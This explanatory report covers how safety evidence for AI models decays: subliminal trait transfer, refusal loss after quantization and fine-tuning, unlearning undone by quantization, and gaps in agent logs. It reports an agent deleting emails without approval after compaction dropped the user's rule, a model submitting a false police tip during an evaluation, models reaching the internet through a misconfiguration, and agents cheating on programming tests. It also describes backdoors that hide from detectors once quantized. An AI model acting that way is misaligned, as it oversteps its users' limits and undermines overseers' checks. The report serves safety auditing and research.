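*d* · *s* = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, and there is no reason to expect its steps to line up with *d*. The calculation gives only the direction, so the step may be too small to change the student's behavior.

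In experiments, traits have usually passed from a teacher model to a student only when both share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers did not observe the effect when the two came from different original models. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions, so using a different base model doesn't always prevent it.

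The effect is also brittle, according to two studies cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a *steering vector*, a fixed shift in its internal activity that makes its answers more likely to show the trait. In that paper's experiments, subliminal learning appeared only when the student trained a small adapter, not when training could change all its weights. Many developers do train adapters because it costs less, so this finding reduces the risk but does not remove it.

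A harmful trait could spread the same way as a love of owls, and reading the training data may not reveal it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filtering by meaning may not be enough, and instead examines training that penalises the student for drifting from its original behaviour. Researchers still need to find out whether traits persist when a student then teaches another student.

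An accurate description of a dataset can omit the most important fact, which is that the data can change a model's preferences. For example, a dataset card might correctly say "number sequences, filtered for references to animals" without mentioning this. To show the risk, the card would also have to name the model that generated the numbers, its instructions and its base model. Developers who know which base model their own model comes from could then check whether it is the same one.

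## Safety test results after quantization and fine-tuning

A safety score describes one set of weights, run in one particular way. To produce it, a developer sends a model harmful requests and measures how often it refuses. The result depends on:

- the weights and the precision at which the computer stores them;
- the prompt format and any standing instructions;
- the settings that control how the model picks words;
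- the choice of test requests;
- the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a refusal.

Like the copied model card described earlier, a safety test report that identifies the model only by name can go out of date when someone quantizes or fine-tunes the model, without causing any check to fail. The only way to find out whether the score still holds is to rerun the test.

### Compressed models that pass quality checks but refuse less

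Many developers first check whether a compressed model's ordinary answers are still good and, if so, skip or postpone the safety tests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tried this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and storage format, covering six open models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Six combinations are baselines, and the other 45 are compressed versions. Of the compressed versions, 34 are GGUF files at six levels of compression, and 11 use AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that store weights in 4 bits and use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

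Each version answered up to 735 ordinary prompts, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness and social bias. A version counts as a hidden failure if:

- its quality score fell by no more than 2 percentage points; and
- its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

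A version whose quality improved also meets the first condition. Nine versions met both conditions, and one narrowly missed on quality. The table reports quality as BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
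| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are hidden failures. Two more, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them.

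The three largest losses all come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The losses in the other six hidden failures were between 12 and 23 points. A slightly stricter rule than the 10-point limit would exclude two of these, reducing the count from nine to seven without changing the general finding.

Kadadekar also paired every quality measure with every safety measure, 36 pairings in all, and correlated each pair within each model. In every pairing, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This is weak evidence, because noise alone would produce almost the same result. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same direction only about 3% of the time. Kadadekar accepts that these correlations have little statistical power and treats the hidden failures as the decisive evidence.

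### Milder formats did much better

The number in a GGUF format's name is roughly the number of bits per weight. The next table shows the largest change in refusal rate for each format, this time using a judge model, an AI model that classifies each answer as a refusal or not. With the judge model, the worst case is 57 points instead of 68.

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Versions that Kadadekar's protocol rejected |
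|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 | 5 |

Kadadekar did not reject any version quantized at Q5_K_M or milder, but recommends reviewing even these before release. Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store most weights in about 4 bits, yet their worst results are about 50 points apart. Users therefore can't tell which result to expect from a model card that lists only "4-bit".

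It isn't clear why some versions refused so much less often. In a follow-up, Kadadekar looked for the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in others, but it did so in both good and bad versions. The direction in the model's internal activity that other researchers associate with refusing hardly changed in any version. None of the four internal measurements identified the dangerous versions.

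The study covers only single requests in English, and its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about much larger ones. Two AI models judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers that Gemma 3 12B had already labelled, and the two agreed on 89.9% of them. None of the ten cases changed category. An error peculiar to one judge is therefore unlikely, but both could make the same mistakes, and nobody has checked their disagreements by hand.

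### A screen based on how a model refuses

Models often begin their refusals with the same few words. In Kadadekar's tests, versions that refused less also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways and to write longer ones. Kadadekar turned this into a score called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI):

RTSI = Σ *w*ᵢ · *φ*ᵢ

Each *φ*ᵢ is the size of the change in one feature from the baseline, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight *w*ᵢ is larger for features that tracked lost refusals more closely. The four features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals are spread across openings, and their average length.

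For the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 0.335 and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. This version scored 0.43, which counts as high risk. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk.

The index put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in the low-risk group, and all ten problem cases were among the other 22. With only ten cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate goes down to 72%. Kadadekar also chose the features and cut-offs using the same versions. Leaving out one version at a time and refitting the weights gave the same result, but this doesn't test the choice of features. Kadadekar presents the index only as a way to decide which versions need direct safety tests first, and advises recalibrating it for other judges, models above 13 billion parameters, longer conversations and other languages.

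The screen may save less work than it seems. A developer still has to send the model harmful requests and collect its refusals, so the screen mainly saves the work of judging the answers and running the other safety tests. The index also needs some refusals to analyse. When Kadadekar applied it to published answers from two different models, one of which had refused nothing, it returned a score of 0.0 and the label "low", with a warning that the features were missing. A developer who saved only the label would have a reassuring record for a model that never refused.

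### The test setup can matter as much as the compression

Two versions of Llama 3.2 1B gained more than 8 points in quality, which is odd because compression discards information and should rarely improve a model's answers. Something besides the weights may have changed. Kadadekar kept the text-generation settings fixed but ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ files in others. Programs can differ in how they format a prompt, for example. If such a difference affected these results, the software caused part of the loss in refusals. Users of that software would still get a model that refuses less, but quantizing it again wouldn't solve the problem.

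The measured refusal rate also depends on the scoring method. Kadadekar counted refusals both by searching for typical phrases and by asking the judge model. For the Q4_K_M version of Mistral 7B, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for the same answers.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured the effect of setup directly, though on general knowledge and maths questions instead of safety. Singh left a model with 1.5 billion parameters unchanged and varied the test setup in five ways. For each, Singh computed

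*R* = share of results that changed with the setup / average share that changed with quantization

*R* ranged from 0.84 to 1.59, so changing the setup altered individual results about as much as quantizing the model did, and sometimes more. Using a different rule to extract final answers from the same model-written text raised the reported maths score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

This exploratory study tested one small model on 400 knowledge questions and 200 maths questions, so the ratio could be quite different for refusals. But it gives developers good reason to run the original and compressed models in the same setup. If they compare a new result with a score from somebody else's report, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from compression.

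### What an equivalence test needs

A compressed model can score almost the same as the original even when its results on individual test items change, because gains on some items offset losses on others. Developers often call the two models equivalent because the score barely changed. If *b* is the share of items that only the original gets right, and *c* is the share that only the compressed model gets right, the score changes by *c* − *b*, but the two models' results differ on *b* + *c* of the items.

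Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 maths questions, using five versions of each. On average, their scores were 0.58 percentage points apart, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the questions (only GPTQ was right on 9.12%, and only AWQ on 8.54%). Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical scores in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

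Compression can also change which requests a model refuses without changing its refusal rate. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, a compressed model might newly answer 40 about weapons and newly refuse 40 about insults. Most people would consider it less safe than the original.

Singh proposes a short reporting standard for claims of equivalence. Applied to refusals, it would work like this:

1. Before testing, state the largest drop *m* that would be acceptable.
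2. Run both models on the same requests in the same setup, and check that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below *m*.
3. Report *b* + *c* next to the change in the refusal rate.
4. State how many requests the test needed and how many it used.
5. Publish the result for every request, so that others can repeat the calculation.

The second step is stricter than looking for a significant difference and finding none, because a small test will rarely find one. The number of requests needed is about

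*n* ≈ 6.2 · (*b* + *c*) / *m*²

If the two models disagree on 10% of requests and the developer will accept a drop of 2 percentage points, the test needs about 1,550 requests. A limit of 1 percentage point requires four times as many. These figures assume no true difference between the models. If the compressed model is slightly worse, the test must be larger.

The formula gives an 80% chance of passing a test that only has to rule out a drop, such as a test of refusals. Singh also uses it for tests that must rule out both a drop and a rise, where the chance of passing is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 40% more items, which would increase Singh's planning figure for the maths comparison from 2,730 questions to about 3,780.

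Kadadekar's 468 safety prompts are enough to detect a drop of 60 points. But even if all of them had tested refusals, they could show that a quantized model was within 2 points of the original only if the two differed on no more than about 3% of prompts. The good results for Q5_K_M are encouraging, but they don't establish that it is equivalent to the original.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with an acceptable difference set in advance or item-by-item results for the relevant tasks, so outsiders can't check the results. Five had too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten were based on enough questions to test for a difference limit of 2 points, by Singh's formula. Whether the eleventh was depended on an assumed rate of disagreement. The audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false.

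Even a sound test covers only the file the developer tested. Singh made five GPTQ and five AWQ versions of each of four models, using a different random sample of calibration text for each version. In five of the eight comparisons, the sample determined which method scored better. Two people who follow the same procedure can therefore produce files that behave differently. A test report should identify the tested file by its hash, which would also let a release process reject untested files.

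### Unlearned material that returns

Some records state that a developer has removed something from a model. A company might tell a publisher that its model no longer remembers certain books, or tell a person that it has removed their data as European privacy law allows them to request. Retraining a model without the material is usually too expensive, so developers use *unlearning*, a short round of further training that minimises

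*L*_forget + *α* · *L*_retain

The first term penalises the model for retaining the unwanted material, and the second penalises it for losing material it should keep. *α* sets their relative weight.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found that 4-bit quantization could undo much of the effect of unlearning. With unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table shows results for one of these methods, applied to a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels. Each score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 for an exact match.

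| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Unlearning seems to work as well as retraining at full precision, but once quantized to 4 bits, the unlearned model reproduces almost as much of the novels as the original does. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with AWQ and GPTQ on a set of news articles.

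Rounding explains most of this. A simple quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N* − 1), where *w* is the weights in a block and *N* is the number of bits. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 5 to 9, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, which erases the change, but 8-bit rounding preserves it by giving about 4.7 and 9.4.

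Unlearning changes the weights very little, because larger changes would damage the rest of the model. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries spaced Δ apart, a small change *δ* pushes a weight across a boundary with probability *δ*/Δ. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates changes of about 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3.1 8B, with a 4-bit step Δ of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, so about one weight in a thousand would round to a different value. *QUAIL* (2026) found experimentally that more than 99.9% of weights stayed in the same 4-bit interval after standard unlearning. The quantized "unlearned" model is therefore nearly identical to the quantized original.

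The 2024 figures describe the methods of that time, and researchers have since tried several remedies. Zhang and colleagues suggested making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted material. With one unlearning method, this cut the 4-bit model's score for reproducing the novels from 17.9 to 0.0, but it also cut accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 32.7% to 0.18%. The damage was much smaller with other unlearning methods, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the approach is very sensitive to its settings.

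Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, found that quantization can still restore unlearned knowledge. After 4-bit quantization, a model's retained knowledge of a set of news articles rose from about 13% to 54%. They attribute this to the shape of the training objective, in which the model forgets only within a narrow range of weights, and rounding moves the weights out of that range. They therefore simulate rounding during unlearning and train only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

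With one method, this reduced the 4-bit model's score on questions about the removed articles from 50.1 to 28.3. A 4-bit model that had never trained on those articles scored 36.0 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. But the score on articles the model was supposed to remember also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

*Forgetting That Sticks* locates the parts of the model that hold a fact and makes every change there large enough to survive rounding. *QUAIL* trains the model to forget by a wide enough margin in its output scores that rounding can't reverse the result. These methods make a removal claim more plausible, but the developer still has to test the 4-bit version before making a claim about it.

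For some safety checks, testing the compressed version is not enough either. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers, so that a small pattern in a picture made the model give a chosen wrong answer. The five detection methods they tested found the backdoor in 20% of cases at full precision and in none after 8-bit quantization, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The methods were weak even at full precision, but the result suggests developers should scan both the original and the compressed file. Scanning only the original could miss an attack, because an attacker can design a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

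### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. After training on one such collection, the Llama model answered about 16% of harmful requests, up from under 1%. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but did not reliably remove it. Both models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

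*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't" normally goes on to refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" normally goes on to help. Fine-tuning on helpful answers can weaken refusals because nearly every example teaches the model to begin helpfully.

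Refusal rates can be very sensitive to fine-tuning, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1). If fine-tuning makes a helpful opening 20 times as likely relative to a refusal, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, and the model refuses only 83% of the time. The developer may never notice, because the model already began its answers to harmless requests helpfully.

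The 2025 paper proposes limiting how much fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first few tokens. In its tests, this preserved most refusals while the model still learned its new task. But the developer doing the fine-tuning has to choose this method, and someone who only wants a better customer-service bot may not know that refusals are at risk.

The explanation also fits Kadadekar's observation that compressed models that refuse less often begin their refusals less consistently. This suggests that tests should record how answers begin as well as the overall refusal rate, though it doesn't show that quantization and fine-tuning do the same damage.

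A low refusal rate doesn't reveal whether the model still recognises a harmful request. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, distinguish three possibilities:

- the model recognises the danger and refuses;
- the model recognises the danger but answers anyway;
- the model no longer recognises the danger.

Their method reads the model's internal activity just before it writes its first word. It counts signs of concepts such as risk and illegality, and compares 313 forbidden requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. The main score is

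P(*φ*_danger > *φ*_harmless)

where *φ* is the strength of the safety signal for a randomly chosen request of each kind. A score of 0.5 means that the model doesn't distinguish them, and 1 means that it always does.

Prosvirnin and colleagues scored six models at three levels of precision, including one with extra safety training and one with weakened safety training. The score separated models with strong internal recognition of danger from those with weak recognition. A developer could use it to decide how to repair a fine-tuned model, since one that still detects danger may only need retraining to refuse. The score can't replace testing the model's answers, because a model with a high score can still answer a harmful request.

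A watermark in the weights can't replace safety testing, because it can survive quantization and still correctly identify a model's developer when the developer's safety score no longer applies.

### When EU rules require new documentation

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including test results. It doesn't say exactly when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the European Commission uses the computation involved:

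training computation for the modification > ⅓ × training computation for the original model

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for original models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of training text. If a model was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train all its weights on about 670 billion more to reach it. Fine-tuning with three passes over 50,000 chats of 500 tokens each uses 75 million tokens, or about 0.004% of the original amount. Standard quantization after training uses hardly any training computation.

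The Commission chose this threshold because it expects such a large modification to change a model significantly. But refusals can weaken after far less training. Because the threshold is only indicative, a regulator could argue that a small modification significantly changes a powerful model's systemic risk if it removes the model's refusals. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than a third of the original model's computation. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

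A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that later development by the provider, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model. Providers must keep their documentation up to date throughout the model's life. A company that releases a 4-bit version of its own model therefore seems to need up-to-date test results for it, while a third party who uploads one has no such duty under these rules. Providers of free and open-source models are also exempt from the technical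 documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

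## Agent logs after rotation, sampling and summarizing

Safety tests only show how a model behaved before it was deployed, so investigators need logs to find out what an AI agent did on a particular day afterwards. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, editing files or filling in web forms. The *harness*, the software that runs the agent and calls the tools for it, usually writes the log. Ordinary log maintenance can delete entries, keep only a sample of them or replace them with summaries long before anyone knows they matter.

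### What a log has to record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a made-up case in which a firm's agent emails a confidential document to a journalist. To reconstruct the action, investigators need at least five items, linked by a shared identifier.

| Item | What it shows | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who asked for what, and with which limits | Whether the agent or the user made the mistake |
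| Authorization | Who approved this recipient and this attachment | Whether anyone allowed the action |
| Model version | Which model, instructions and tools were in use | Which system to test or repair |
| Tool call | The exact command and its arguments | Where the email went and what it contained |
| Result | What the tool returned, including errors | Whether the email was delivered |

It is easy to record authorization badly. In Zhao's case, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the firm's authorization server never issued an approval for that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that something happened in the interface under a user's account.

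*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system with eight fields per event. Besides most of the items above, the system records which documents the agent had read, the results of the automatic policy checks and which other agent delegated the task. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, which varies between model versions and which some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log.

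### A storage limit and a late discovery

*Log rotation* closes a log file at a set size or age and eventually deletes the oldest files. Without it, logs would fill the disk and could stop the service. If the limit is *L* gigabytes and the agent writes *v* gigabytes a day, the log reaches back

*L* / *v* days

A 50 GB limit holds 25 days of logs at 2 GB a day. If the firm's staff start using the agent ten times as much, the same limit holds 2.5 days, and new entries replace all the older ones within that time, even though nobody has changed a setting. An agent stuck in a loop can cause the same surge and delete the record of how it got stuck.

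Whether 25 days is enough depends on how long a problem takes to be discovered. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, CBS News reported. Two days later, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour.

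A company that limits its logs to 50 GB and writes 2 GB a day would have deleted its July 18 entries by August 12. At 20 GB a day, it would have deleted them by July 21. Keeping 81 days of logs would take 162 GB at the lower rate and 1,620 GB at the higher one. This company is hypothetical, and the figures are not evidence of what Anthropic's own logs held.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's tip records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The website therefore still had a record after 81 days that could confirm the submission, whatever had happened to the sender's logs.

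Other incidents take even longer to find. A misconfiguration let several Claude models reach the open internet during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts for such cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic reported that a first scan missed one incident from January 2026, which came to light only in August. Anthropic could run a second scan because it still had the transcripts.

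### Legal minimums and reasons to delete

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. An EU amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Zhao reports that they now apply from December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what the deployer uses it for.

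At 2 GB a day, six months of logs take about 365 GB, so the 50 GB limit would be far too small even before use increased. Six months can also be too short. A company that deleted each transcript after exactly six months would have none left from January by the start of August.

Keeping everything forever would also break the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. An agent's log can contain whole emails, customer records and medical questions, often about people who never used the agent. A long archive of such material is also attractive to thieves.

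One compromise is to keep a small record of each action for a long time and its full content for a short time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' version, the long-lived record contains the time, the tool's name and a hash of the content, while the content itself is encrypted and stored separately. The company can later delete the content without invalidating the record.

The system adds 512 bytes per event. If the imaginary firm's 2 GB a day come from 100,000 events, these records take about 51 MB a day, and 50 GB holds more than two and a half years of them. Even if use rises tenfold, 50 GB holds about 98 days of records, which would have covered the 81 days in the Philadelphia case. But a hash of deleted content helps only if someone else still has a copy of the content to compare with it.

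### Sampled traces

A *trace* is the set of linked log entries from one run of an agent. Full traces are large, so many monitoring systems keep only a random sample. A 5% sample of a million runs is plenty to estimate averages such as how long a run takes, but the trace needed to reconstruct one particular event will probably be missing.

Suppose an incident involves four traces, one for each agent that took part, and the system keeps each trace with an independent probability of 5%. The chance of keeping at least one is

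1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

and the chance of keeping all four is

0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. For a 95% chance of keeping all four, the system would have to keep 98.7% of all traces, which hardly counts as sampling.

Systems can instead give all four agents the same trace identifier and make one sampling decision for the whole incident. The chance of a complete record then rises to 5%, but the chance of having no record rises from 81.5% to 95%. Another common method is to wait until a run has finished and keep every run that ended in an error. This would help with a crashed program but not with a false tip that a website accepted, because software would normally log the submission as a success.

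For accountability, it is more useful to select traces by what the agent did. The system could keep every trace in which the agent sent, paid, deleted or submitted something, and sample those in which it only read. This selection has to wait until the agent has chosen its tools, so the system must store every trace briefly.

### Truncated and redacted fields

Logging software often cuts off fields at a fixed length. That rarely mattered when a log entry was a line of text, but the arguments of an agent's tool call can include an entire email. If the software keeps only the first 1,000 characters and a long message comes before the list of attachments, the log shows that the agent sent an email but not which documents were attached.

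*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of required fields that survive for each action. A log can include every relevant action and still be useless if the required fields are missing. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains.

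Zhao gives an example of how records can be lost without any ill intent. The agent's log entry for one email lacks the identifier that would connect it to an approval, and the authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Because the email may have been approved, the correct verdict is "undecidable" rather than "unapproved", and the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

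Redaction deliberately causes a similar loss. If the software replaces every address with the same placeholder, investigators can't tell a client's address from a journalist's. Giving each address its own code name preserves the difference, and the firm can restrict access to the list that links code names to addresses. A plain hash is a poor code name because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

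Encryption lets a company postpone the choice. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues gives each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. This protects bystanders in a cooperative audit, but not if a court orders the company to hand over the key from which it derives the others.

### Summaries that leave out the rules

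A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called *context compaction*. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the summary becomes the agent's only record of the text it replaces, and the next summary builds on it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the full history can remain in storage, although the agent no longer acts on it.

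Investigators need the full history because the summaries may omit a limit the user set. They also need the summaries to check whether that limit was still in the agent's context when it acted. Otherwise they may conclude that the agent ignored an instruction that was no longer in its context, and try to fix how the agent follows instructions rather than how its history is summarized.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with an email inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act without their approval. After about 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the conversation, and the agent received a scripted user message to continue, which did not authorize any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without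 approval afterwards.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions where it was missing, 28 led to deletions (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explains much but not all of the harm.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added instructions like this to long conversations, and the compaction methods retained 17% of them on average. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. The average may understate retention in ordinary use, because the researchers made some of the test texts by joining unrelated conversations, and a rule from the first of more than a hundred conversations could reasonably look out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that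 occurred naturally in software projects.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on long programming tasks. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one. The first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Some of this rise may come from which runs lasted that long, since the models that lost the most rules also tended to compact often. The models differed greatly:

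| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

The harness had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. All three models have successors now, which may lose fewer rules.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. The first summaries after the users' instructions kept 81% of 269 instructions, or about 75% according to a second AI judge. These summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a missing feature request from its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

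Developers may not notice these losses, because task scores can remain high. Among the models that compacted often enough to test, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same whether compaction began early or late. Cheating in the programming tests started before the first compaction, so the rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on a related problem in agents that store memories between sessions. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, software that merged an agent's memories kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on using it. The memory then carried more authority than its source gave it. Labeling each stored memory with the authority its source gave it eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

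The same paper suggests that rewriting, more than shortening, causes constraints to disappear. It cites a study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarizing them. But that study measured how many tasks the agents solved, and Salle and colleagues note that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it. Wang and colleagues tested keeping only the five most recent turns, which rewrote nothing and still lost almost every instruction given at the start.

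Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of the user's constraints by adding a step that finds them and attaches them to each summary. A harness could also write the list of constraints to the log, with the text of each summary, so that investigators can see which rules the agent still had when it acted.

### Work passed from one agent to another

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that requests help from a second. The second runs an add-on from another company, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only that last call, an investigator can identify the second agent but can't tell who started the task or why the add-on was involved.

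The identifier can be lost when the first agent passes on its request as plain text, the second company's system assigns a new number, or an employee pastes the result into a support ticket. The delegation field in *Agent Flight Recorder* addresses this by storing the hash of the log entry for the first agent's request. Investigators can follow these hashes from one log to the next if both companies still have the entries.

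When no identifiers remain, the text may still contain clues to which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues report testing a method that gives each agent its own hidden signal in its choice of words, much like a text watermark. An auditor with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%.

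This result is only slightly better than nothing. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' poor scores suggest that the measure is stricter than a simple guess, but a result at this level could hardly justify blaming a particular company. The method also identifies who wrote a text, but it can't show who deleted a file or whether an action broke a rule. Nian and colleagues present it as a fallback, not a substitute for good logs.

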